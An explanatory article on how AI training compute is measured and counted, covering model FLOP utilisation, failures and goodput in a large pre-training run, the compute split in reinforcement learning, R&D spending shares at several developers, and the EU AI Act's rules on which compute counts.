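At the peak speed of its 6,144 GPUs, Beam's pre-training would have taken 2.8 days. It took 21.9. The standard measure of this gap is model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, which a 2022 paper on Google's PaLM model popularised:

MFU = model FLOP per second / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip).

Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) has the same denominator as MFU, but its numerator counts the FLOP the hardware performs, including recomputation. HFU is therefore at least as high as MFU. More recomputation can raise HFU without making training any faster, which is a good reason to use MFU when comparing runs.

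In Korthikanti and colleagues' largest test, a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s had an MFU of 42.1% with full recomputation and 54.2% with their improved method. Full recomputation executes a third more FLOP than the model needs, so an MFU of 42.1% corresponds to an HFU of about 56%. HFU with the new method was about 55%, so nearly all the gain in MFU came from avoiding repeated computation.

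Typical MFU for language models is 20% to 60%, according to Erben and colleagues. Beam is near the bottom of that range. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady running. The average was 18% because each restart began with a slow period. Each of Beam's chips still did more useful work per second than the A100s of 2022. Beam's chips have about seven times the peak speed, so at 21% each did around 470 trillion useful FLOP per second, compared with 170 trillion for an A100 at 54.2%.

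Memory traffic is one cause of low MFU. A chip can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from memory. In a large matrix multiplication, it uses each number many times, so fetching hardly slows it down. Other operations, such as adding two lists of activations or rescaling them, use each number only once or twice, and the arithmetic units are idle for most of that time. According to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, these operations account for a small percentage of the FLOP but a large percentage of the time.

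Communication between chips also takes time. When several groups of chips train copies of the model on different parts of a batch, they must combine their gradients before the optimizer step. In Korthikanti and colleagues' test, going from one copy to eight lengthened a step from 37.83 to 39.15 seconds, and they thought overlapping this communication better with the backward pass could remove nearly all of the increase. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) increased the number of processors for a 220-billion-parameter model from 384 to 12,288 on Aurora, an American supercomputer. Scaling efficiency was around 90% at the larger size, so 32 times the hardware gave about 29 times the speed.

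Mixture-of-experts models need extra communication, because each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, cites measurements in which communication took 32% of training time for such a model and 43.6% of the time in forward passes, and MFU fell from 32.5% to 27.9%. It also cites cases where MFU was below 10%.

Pipelines leave gaps as well. In a pipeline, each group of chips holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next group. The last group has nothing to do until the first piece of the batch arrives, and the first group runs out of forward work before the gradients come back. With p groups and m pieces per batch, the idle fraction is about

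(p − 1)/(p + m − 1).

Eight groups would be idle 47% of the time with eight pieces and 10% of the time with 64. However, a developer who has run out of memory or wants small batches may not be able to use more pieces.

Beam's pre-training also lost time to failures. It had 103 recoveries, about one every five hours. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the next training step, but the chips took another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of their normal MFU, and in 19 cases the run crashed again before it had returned to full speed. Goodput, which Reflection defines as the share of time that went to steps it kept, was 77% for the whole run and 92.3% for the last fifth of the steps, after engineers had fixed many of the causes of failure.

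About 8 percentage points of the missing 23% were periods when Reflection used the cluster for something else. That leaves about 15 points, or 3.3 days, for failures. If each of the 103 recoveries had taken the median time, they would have added up to only 0.7 days, so most of the loss must have come from a few long outages and from work the run had to repeat. After a crash, training resumes from the last saved copy of the model, and the steps since then are lost. Those steps used FLOP, unlike the time spent waiting, but a 6ND count of the finished model leaves them out.

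Failures can waste less compute than this. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours during Llama 3's training reduced MFU by only about 1%. They also expect a cluster of 100,000 GPUs to have a hardware failure roughly every 30 minutes, so recovery time matters more as clusters grow.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) combines these losses in one formula. It divides model FLOP by MFU times goodput to get the FLOP the chips could have done at peak speed in the time they were occupied. In its experiments on 64 GPUs, a comparison between two model designs gave a different result on this measure than on model FLOP. For Beam, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ / (0.18 × 0.77) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone who knew only the number of GPUs and the length of the run, and assumed peak speed, would wrongly put Beam well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

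MFU can also mislead, because it depends on which operations count as model FLOP. Beam's MFU fell to 13.7% when Reflection trained on contexts of 32,000 tokens and to 7.7% at 512,000. But Reflection used 6N FLOP per token throughout, which leaves out attention. If single documents had filled the longest contexts, including attention would have roughly doubled both the model FLOP and the MFU. The real documents were probably shorter, so the drop comes partly from lower efficiency and partly from leaving out attention.

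### When two estimates disagree

Training compute can be estimated from operation counts or from hardware time, and with full information the two estimates should agree. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models whose developers had published enough to calculate both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68.

They suggest that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the mean is within a factor of about 1.18 of each. Averaging is reasonable when the errors are independent. It helps less if a developer has calculated utilisation from the 6N rule, as Reflection did, because a mistake in N would then affect both estimates in the same way.

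The hardware and parameter methods can disagree even when both are correct. If the developer used full recomputation and the estimator uses HFU, the hardware method gives 8ND and the parameter method gives 6ND, which differ by a factor of 1.33.

An outsider using the hardware method can also easily be off by a factor of two if they don't know the number format. Chips can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and each halving typically doubles the peak speed. An H100, the GPU that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit ones. If 1,000 H100s train a model for 30 days at 40% utilisation, the total is 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the 40% refers to the 16-bit peak and 2.1 × 10²⁴ when it refers to the 8-bit peak.

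Many runs mix formats, for example using 8-bit numbers for most matrix multiplications and 16 or 32 bits for more delicate operations. The estimator then has to use the peak for each phase or for the format of the main multiplications. When models with different formats share a GPU, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak of the smallest format. This may overestimate the total but is unlikely to miss a large run.

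Hobbhahn's 2021 measurements depend on a similar choice. Utilisation on a single GPU was between 30% and 75% for most networks, assuming the software had converted 32-bit numbers to 16-bit ones. Without the conversion, the GPU's peak throughput would have been half as high and the top result would have been 150%, which is impossible, so either the conversion took place or the counts contained another error.

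The parameter method avoids this problem because 6ND is the same in every format. Erben and colleagues think all operations should count equally, since models trained with the same number of FLOP perform almost equally well in 16 and 32 bits. Counting them equally makes sense if FLOP are a proxy for what a model can do, but it is less satisfactory as a measure of cost, because 8-bit operations take roughly half as many chip-hours as the same number of 16-bit operations.

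### One run in FLOP and GPU-hours

Beam's pre-training took 3.2 million GPU-hours. The table divides both the FLOP and the hours. The FLOP include attention, at Reflection's figure of 2%, and the optimizer row assumes Adam's 18 FLOP per parameter. The hours in the first three rows are the time the work would have taken at peak speed.

| Item | FLOP | Share of FLOP | GPU-hours | Share of GPU-hours |
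|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 140,000 | 4% |
| Backward passes | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 67% | 281,000 | 9% |
| Optimizer steps | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0001% | 0.5 | 0% |
| Rest of the time in steps that were kept | none counted | – | 2,065,000 | 64% |
| Failures, restarts and discarded steps | none counted | – | 492,000 | 15% |
| Other uses of the cluster | none counted | – | 251,000 | 8% |
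| Total | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 100% | 3,229,000 | 100% |

The first three rows imply an MFU of about 17% during the steps that were kept, slightly below Reflection's average of 18%.

The 9% for backward passes is the time they would have needed on perfectly efficient chips, and they actually took much more. Most of the 2.1 million hours in the fourth row passed during forward and backward passes, while chips waited for data or ran below peak speed. If this time divides in the same proportion as the FLOP, backward passes took 51% of all GPU-hours. If it divides according to the 61% share of time that Korthikanti and colleagues measured without recomputation, they took 47%. Reflection had to pay for every hour or forgo another use of the chips, so about half the hardware cost went to backward passes, even though they made up two thirds of the model FLOP.

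Reflection's count excludes recomputation. If the chips had recomputed every forward pass, they would have executed another 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have taken up about 140,000 of the hours in the fourth row. The run would still have taken 21.9 days, but its hardware FLOP would have been 4.5 × 10²⁴, and the backward pass would have made up 50% of that.

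## Reinforcement learning: compute spent on generating experience

In pre-training, the backward pass can take two thirds of the FLOP because the text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model must first generate the rollouts it learns from. Generation uses only forward passes, so the backward pass takes a smaller share of the total. How much smaller depends mostly on how much the model generates for each example it learns from.

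### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published in 2017, is an extreme case. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a neural network that takes a board position and returns a probability for every move and a prediction of who will win.

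Before each move, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations instead of simply playing the move the network rates highest. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows promising moves through positions the search has already examined until it reaches a new one. The network evaluates the new position, and the search uses the result to update its average value for every move that led there. After the last simulation, the program chooses a move, favouring those the search visited most often.

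Each position then becomes a training example. The loss is

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²,

where z is the actual winner of the game and v the network's prediction, π is the share of visits each move received in the search, and p is the network's own move probabilities. The last term discourages large parameters. Training therefore pushes the network to guess in one evaluation what the search found in 1,600.

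AlphaGo Zero's search takes about 1,600 forward passes per move. Training on the resulting position takes one forward and one backward pass, which together require as much computation as three forward passes. Generating a position therefore takes about 530 times (1,600/3) as much computation as learning from it once. Erben and colleagues, who used AlphaGo Zero to test which operations a legal threshold should count, estimate 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move for the search and 10¹¹ for the training, a ratio of 540.

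They don't show how they arrived at these figures, but the figures fit the larger of the two networks DeepMind trained, which has 40 blocks of two convolutional layers. Each layer applies 3-by-3 filters to 256 numbers at each of the board's 361 points. This takes 2 × 361 × 9 × 256 × 256 FLOP, or about 4.3 × 10⁸, so 80 layers take 3.4 × 10¹⁰. Multiplying by 1,600 gives 5.4 × 10¹³, and multiplying by three instead gives 10¹¹. The smaller network has 20 blocks, which halves both figures and leaves the ratio the same.

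Silver and colleagues give the number of games and training batches for both runs. Combined with the 250 moves per game assumed in Modern Descartes' *AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis on a personal blog, these figures imply that the network trained on each position about once. The ratio would matter less if the network had trained on each position hundreds of times.

| | Three-day run, 20 blocks | Forty-day run, 40 blocks |
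|---|---|---|
| Games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Positions generated, at 250 per game | 1.2 billion | 7.3 billion |
| Positions in training batches (2,048 each) | 1.4 billion | 6.3 billion |
| Average uses of each position | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Estimated FLOP for search | 3 × 10²² | 4 × 10²³ |
| Estimated FLOP for training | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Backward share | 0.15% | 0.11% |

A different guess about game length would hardly change the last row. The backward share would reach half only if the network had trained on each position about 1,600 times.

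DeepMind spent so much compute on search because it made the training examples better than the network could produce alone. In the final tests, the larger network had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 3,055 when it played its most probable move and 5,185 with search. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games, which take no search to generate. That network predicted human experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

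### Counting FLOP per rollout token

Language models usually generate rollouts without a tree search, so the imbalance is much smaller. In GRPO, a common method, the model generates several answers to the same problem, and a program scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. If correct answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and two of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. (Many versions also divide by the standard deviation.) The policy update then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

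Generating a token takes one forward pass, or 2N FLOP. The policy update takes the usual 6N, which includes a second forward pass because the software that generates text discards most of the activations from the first. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts 8N per token. The backward pass is 4N of that, or 50%.

Some developers also run a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. To keep the trained model from drifting too far from this copy, they penalise it for assigning very different probabilities. The reference model's forward pass raises the total to 10N and lowers the backward pass's share to 40%.

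Erben and colleagues use the figure 8N differently, for preference tuning of Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI. Their figure covers 6N for training and 2N for the reference model, but leaves out generating the answers. A total of "8ND" can therefore cover training plus either generation or a reference model.

Both counts assume that the model trains once on every token it generates. Often it generates more. Developers may discard rollouts that carry no gradient because every answer to a problem got the same score, or generate a large pool and keep the most useful part. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, count the two kinds of token separately, at 2N for each token the model generates and 6N for each token it trains on. If the model generates r tokens for every one it trains on, and there is no reference model, the backward share is

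4 / (2r + 6).

The last column of the table adds a reference model that reads only the tokens used for training.

| Tokens generated per token trained on (r) | Total FLOP per token trained on | Share for generation | Backward share | Backward share with reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8N | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| 4 | 14N | 57% | 29% | 25% |
| 10 | 26N | 77% | 15% | 14% |

When r = 0, the formula gives a backward share of two thirds, as in ordinary pre-training. When r = 1,600, it gives 0.12%, close to the result for AlphaGo Zero, counting each search evaluation as a generated token. A developer can also reduce r below 1 by training on the same rollouts more than once. Using each rollout twice gives a backward share of 57%, though the rollouts then come from a slightly older version of the model than the one being trained.

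Hard problems can require a very high r. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, finding one correct solution takes about 2,000N FLOP per token of that solution, while training on it once takes 6N per token. Setlur and colleagues tried to get more training out of solutions that take this much compute to find. They chose 1,000 maths problems that a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had failed to solve in 512 attempts, and kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. They then cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length and had the model continue from each cut. The model also practised on the original problems. The training software skipped the gradient on the text before the cut, so the model learned only from what it wrote itself.

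This method reached the same training reward with about half the compute of the best alternative, which trained directly on the correct solutions before starting reinforcement learning. The comparison includes the compute for finding the solutions. Because the model started partway through a solution, it generated less than half as many tokens per batch as in standard reinforcement learning.

Limozin and colleagues' totals for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from the Chinese company Alibaba, show how the split changes when some of the training text comes from another model. One method, LUFFY, trains on seven of the model's own rollouts per problem and one solution by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. It took 6.65 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, of which 53% went to backward passes. In a simpler sequence, Limozin and colleagues first trained the model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions alone, which took 2.43 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,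 and then ran a short stage of reinforcement learning, which took 1.20 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Backward passes used 61% of the sequence's compute, and the model's average score on six maths benchmarks was 55.6. LUFFY scored 46.3 in their reproduction and 50.1 in its developers' own report.

These totals omit the compute used to write the solutions. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so generating 46,000 solutions of about 4,200 tokens each takes at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than the short stage of reinforcement learning. Including this compute would lower the backward share of the sequence from 61% to 44%.

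### Reward models and judges

Checking a maths answer against a known solution takes almost no computation. Many tasks have no answer that a simple program can check, so developers use a second neural network to score the rollouts. A reward model with R parameters that reads every rollout adds 2R FLOP per generated token, and the backward share becomes

4N / (2r(N + R) + 6N).

If the reward model is as large as the trained model and r is 1, the share is 40%, the same as with a reference model. If the reward model is ten times as large, the share is 14%. A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a score uses even more compute, because it also has to generate tokens.

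Wilhelm and Kao (2026) studied how best to divide a fixed compute budget among rollouts, policy updates and reward models in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on maths problems, using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. Each problem had two rollouts of at most 2,048 tokens, and each run had a tiny budget of around 10¹⁶ FLOP. They varied the size of the LoRA matrices, the number of training steps and the type of reward. Some rewards followed fixed rules, such as one point for a correct answer or partial credit for a close one. Another came from a process reward model with 7 billion parameters, which scores the individual steps of a solution.

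For each run they calculated the fraction of FLOP that went to policy updates. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the runs with the highest reward had an update fraction of about 0.72 under rule-based rewards and about 0.44 under the process reward model. An update includes a forward pass, so the backward pass takes only part of its FLOP, from half for low-rank LoRA to two thirds for full training. The backward pass therefore took 36% to 48% of these runs' FLOP with rule-based rewards and 22% to 29% with the process reward model.

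It would be a mistake to read 0.72 and 0.44 as the best ways to divide a budget, because the accounting method may have largely determined them. Wilhelm and Kao charge each generated token for N + R parameters and each token in an update for about 0.86N. They leave the constants in their formula unspecified. With the usual 2 and 6, and one use of every rollout, the update fraction under a rule-based reward is

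6 × 0.86 / (2 + 6 × 0.86) = 0.72,

almost regardless of the size of the LoRA matrices. For a 3-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the same calculation gives 15.5 / (20 + 15.5), or 0.44. Any run of this kind would have had about the same fraction, whether it went well or badly. Wilhelm and Kao themselves warn that the lower fraction reflects the cost of the reward model and does not mean that such training needs less learning.

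Other results in the paper suggest that the experiments could not identify an optimum. In the first set of experiments, none of the formulas Wilhelm and Kao used to predict a run's reward from its update fraction did better than always guessing the average. On 500 test problems, the best runs under the five types of reward scored between 69.8% and 71.4%, a gap small enough for chance alone to produce. Wilhelm and Kao used one family of models and few repeat runs, and they do not propose a general rule. They recommend that developers report FLOP separately for rollouts, updates and rewards, whether or not an optimum can be found, because nobody can work out the backward share without those figures.

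### How many rollouts per problem

Developers also have to choose how many answers the model should write for each problem. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, investigated this with about 120,000 hours of computing on H200 GPUs and three base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They divided a budget of C rollouts as

C = B × n × M,

where B is the number of problems in each batch, n the number of rollouts per problem and M the number of updates. With 32 problems per batch, a million rollouts allow about 3,900 updates at n = 8 but only 61 at n = 512.

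The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. With more rollouts, the model improved more slowly at first but kept improving for longer and got further. On problems that the base model solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best number levelled off at about 512, and 2,048 did no better. It levelled off at a lower number on problems with a success rate of 6% or less, because many attempts went to problems that remained unsolved, and the model gained more from frequent updates on the ones it could sometimes solve.

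A large n seems to help partly because problems interfere with each other. An update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another, and Cheng and colleagues found that more rollouts per problem spread the improvement more evenly. The best n also depended on the base model and the amount of data. When they cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best n levelled off at 256, and n = 512 led to overfitting.

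Changing n doesn't change the backward share as long as the model trains on every rollout. At n = 512 the model generates 64 times as many tokens per problem as at n = 8, but it also runs 64 times as many backward passes, so r is still 1. For the same total generation and gradient computation, a larger n means fewer updates, each with a less noisy gradient.

The number of rollouts can vary by problem. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026) start with a few rollouts for each problem in a batch, keep the problems whose scores vary most, and generate more rollouts for those, repeating until they reach a fixed total. In their maths experiments, the standard approach needed up to 2.3 times as many rollouts as this method to reach a target accuracy, and in a coding experiment it needed 1.49 times as many. The model trains on all the rollouts, so the backward pass's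 share of compute stays the same while total compute falls.

### Rollouts take more time than FLOP

Generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP under the 8N count but usually takes far more than a quarter of the time. Jiang and colleagues timed GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on four A40 GPUs and found that generating rollouts took at least half of the total time at various batch sizes. If generation accounts for 25% of the FLOP and 50% of the time, the chips perform a third as many useful FLOP per second during generation as during the rest of the work. Backward passes would then take at most a third of the time, although they account for half of the FLOP.

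Chips are slow at generation because the model writes one token at a time. In a training step, the chip can use each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens at once. During generation, each token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to read all the active weights again at every step. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition per rollout at each step, which is one FLOP per byte. An H100 can do about 300 FLOP in the time it takes to read a byte, so it would have to generate about 300 rollouts at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. In practice it needs more, because attention requires the chip to read separate stored data for each rollout. Rollouts also differ in length, so some chips may be idle while the longest ones finish.

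Reflection also used most of the GPUs in Beam's reinforcement learning for generation, with four to five generating rollouts for each one training. The training GPUs were between a sixth and a fifth of the total. If they spent two thirds of their time on backward passes, those passes took 11% to 13% of all GPU time in this stage.

Converting between FLOP and cost requires a utilisation figure, and estimates for reinforcement learning vary widely. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Epoch AI, March 2026), Denain and Wu estimated what several companies had spent on training. They assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, they give a range of 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix, and they don't explain the difference.

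The geometric mean of the utilisation range is 10% in the main text and about 3.2% in the appendix. Reinforcement learning that takes 10²³ FLOP on H800s (a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips), at $2 per GPU-hour, would cost about $560,000 at 10% utilisation and $1.8 million at 3.2%. The same FLOP in pre-training would cost about $250,000. Denain and Wu may have used either range, so a reader can't tell how much of their estimated spending is for reinforcement learning. The choice of range matters even more when someone has only GPU-hours and wants to know the FLOP.

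### How large reinforcement learning has become

The effect on a final training run depends on how much of the run is reinforcement learning, which until recently was very little. For Tülu 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate that preference tuning took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 0.001% of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the original model. Preference tuning is a simpler method related to reinforcement learning. The estimate leaves out generation, but even a tenfold increase would leave the share negligible.

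The shares grew with reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports a 2025 Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the 6ND rule. If the estimate is right, reasoning training was about 15% of the combined total.

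Other models had much lower shares. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 140,000 H100-hours for its reasoning stage, which Epoch AI converted to about 10²³ FLOP. Nvidia made this model by compressing Llama 3.1 405B, whose pre-training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the reasoning stage added about 0.3%. The conversion implies about 20% utilisation. At the lower rates in Denain and Wu's appendix, the stage would have taken 5% to 50% as many FLOP. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10²⁰ FLOP. Both models learned partly from text written by other models, and "reasoning training" can include supervised fine-tuning, so not all of this compute went to reinforcement learning.

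OpenAI said it used ten times as much compute to train its reasoning model o3 as it had for o1, released four months earlier. Epoch AI took this to refer only to the reasoning stage of training. According to The Decoder, reasoning stages typically took 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP at the time, while the largest training runs exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI calculated that if compute for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it could match the total training compute of leading models as early as 2026.

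Some experimental evidence supports giving reinforcement learning a larger share of compute as budgets grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes small language models that learned chess from human games and then practised on puzzles with reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, reinforcement learning's share of compute in the best-performing runs rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget increased. With a small budget, the model gained more from additional pre-training. This result held for solving a puzzle on the first attempt, but when the larger models had 16 attempts, further pre-training was often the better use of compute. Chess puzzles have a single checkable answer, and the best share could be quite different for a general-purpose model.

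By 2026, at least one model, Beam, had used more GPU time for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. Its reinforcement learning ran for about four weeks on some 10,500 GPUs. That comes to 294,000 GPU-days, compared with 135,000 for pre-training, or 69% of the GPU time in the two stages. Reinforcement learning's share of the FLOP is much less certain. The table gives estimates using the ends of Denain and Wu's two ranges, assuming that all the GPUs had the same peak speed as those used in pre-training.

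| Assumed utilisation in reinforcement learning | Estimated FLOP for reinforcement learning | Estimated share of FLOP in both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7 × 10²³ | 15% |
| 5% | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 46% |
| 10% | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 63% |
| 20% | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 78% |

The low end looks more plausible than it would for many other models. Even in pre-training, Beam's utilisation was only about 13% over all the GPU time, including failures and other uses of the cluster, and generation usually has lower utilisation. If Beam trained on every rollout token once, without a reference model, backward passes made up 54% to 64% of the FLOP over both stages. If it generated four tokens for each one it trained on, the share could have been as low as 37%. Backward passes took about half of all the GPU time in pre-training and an estimated 11% to 13% in reinforcement learning, or about 24% over the two stages together.

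## Experiments, synthetic data and the rules for what counts

Before the final training run, a developer trains smaller models to test ideas, produces synthetic data (text that one model generates to train another) and sometimes trains large models that it never releases. At the few companies with usable figures, this work costs several times as much as the final run.

### Final runs as a share of research spending

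Denain and Wu compared spending on final training runs with total spending on research and development (R&D) compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI had estimated OpenAI's figures a year earlier. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
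|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

For the Chinese companies, the total comes from the filings, but Denain and Wu had to calculate the cost of the final runs. They took the FLOP for each released model, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted it to dollars using their utilisation ranges and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Companies pay for a model's compute some months before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later. If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's training only once.

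To estimate the uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values for price and utilisation. In each repetition they used the same values for all models, reasoning that both depend mostly on the market and the period. Errors in price or utilisation therefore don't average out across models.

MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. MiniMax published too little about it for a precise estimate, so Denain and Wu gave its training cost a median of $18 million and a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They attribute about 40% of the company's training compute for the year to Hailuo 02, although $18 million is more than half of the $32 million in the table. The difference may arise because the medians of skewed estimates don't generally sum to the median of the total. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about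 12%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%.

That 12% is too low, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves the research for Hailuo in the total. Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue. If it also used 32.7% of the R&D compute, final runs for the other models would be about 18% of the compute spending on those models. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its filing covers fees for rented computing but not the cost of research on hardware it owns.

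All three figures are shares of spending, and final runs' shares of FLOP are probably higher. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers debug code or set up the next test. If the other research ran at half the utilisation of the final runs, final runs would take 18% of the FLOP at OpenAI, 22% at Z.ai and 37% at MiniMax, still a minority at each company.

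Gradient computation may still take a large share of research compute, because many experiments are training runs, with two thirds of their FLOP in backward passes. Generating synthetic data and evaluating models use only forward passes. The backward share of a company's R&D compute therefore depends on its mix of these activities, which none of the three companies has published.

### Does it cost less to catch up?

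Denain and Wu considered whether the companies differ because followers need fewer experiments than a company at the frontier. The frontier company has to find out which ideas work at scale, while followers can learn this from publications and rumours, study the behaviour of released models, or train on text those models have written. Followers should therefore spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs.

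MiniMax fits this prediction. Denain and Wu also cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude to train on. Z.ai, at 12.3%, looks much more like OpenAI. It may also have trained on output from other companies' models, since its GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu give this little weight because GLM-5 could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

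MiniMax's 22.6% share is weaker evidence than it looks. Exchanges with Claude would mainly help MiniMax build language models, but its share stands out largely because of its video model, Hailuo. Without Hailuo, the gap between MiniMax and Z.ai disappears or shrinks to a few percentage points, well within the error. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

They hoped that further stock market listings would provide more data. Anthropic's filing has since added totals, but they don't separate final runs from other research. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*, reported $7.33 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Even with a total for R&D, an outsider would need the FLOP of each final run, which is easier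 to estimate for MiniMax and Z.ai because they publish most of their models.

### What the European Union counts

Regulators have to decide how much of this work belongs to a model's training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which puts it in the "systemic risk" category. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Act refers to "cumulative" compute, and one of its recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law) names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what counts. The Act does not list which operations to include.

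The European Commission supplied one in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The version on its website dates from 18 July 2025. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has had the power to impose fines since August 2026.

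The European Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples of compute to include and exclude, and warns that the exclusions may change as technology evolves.

| Providers should count | Providers need not count |
|---|---|
| All compute that directly contributes to parameter updates | Activation recomputation |
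| Forward passes that generate non-public synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generation of publicly accessible synthetic data |
| Training of any existing weights that the developer merges or builds into the model | Training of parent models used in distillation (teaching one model to imitate another) |
| | Training of reward models and other auxiliary models |
| | Evaluations and red-teaming (attacks that test a model's safeguards) |
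| | Research whose only contribution is what people learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data |

To illustrate the rule on discarded samples, the Commission describes a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The developer should count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10. The same reasoning would apply to reinforcement learning, where developers often discard rollouts that produce no gradient.

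A developer that generates 100 samples and discards them all because the method proved useless does not have to count any of them. This is consistent with the general rule, since discarded experiments leave nothing in the model, but the rule can be hard to apply. If the developer keeps two samples from an otherwise failed batch, the whole batch arguably counts.

Excluding public synthetic datasets is harder to defend if compute is meant to measure capability, because a model learns the same things from a dataset whether or not anyone else can download it. The Commission excludes them because developers may be unable to tell synthetic text from the rest of what they collect. But read literally, the exclusion also covers a dataset that a developer generates itself and then publishes.

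The Commission uses a narrower definition of training compute when deciding whether a model is general-purpose. A model that generates language, images or video is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. If the model doesn't pose systemic risk, only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates counts. The same model can therefore have two official totals, one for each threshold.

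The definition also matters to companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these companies take on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Counting more operations towards the original model's compute raises this limit.

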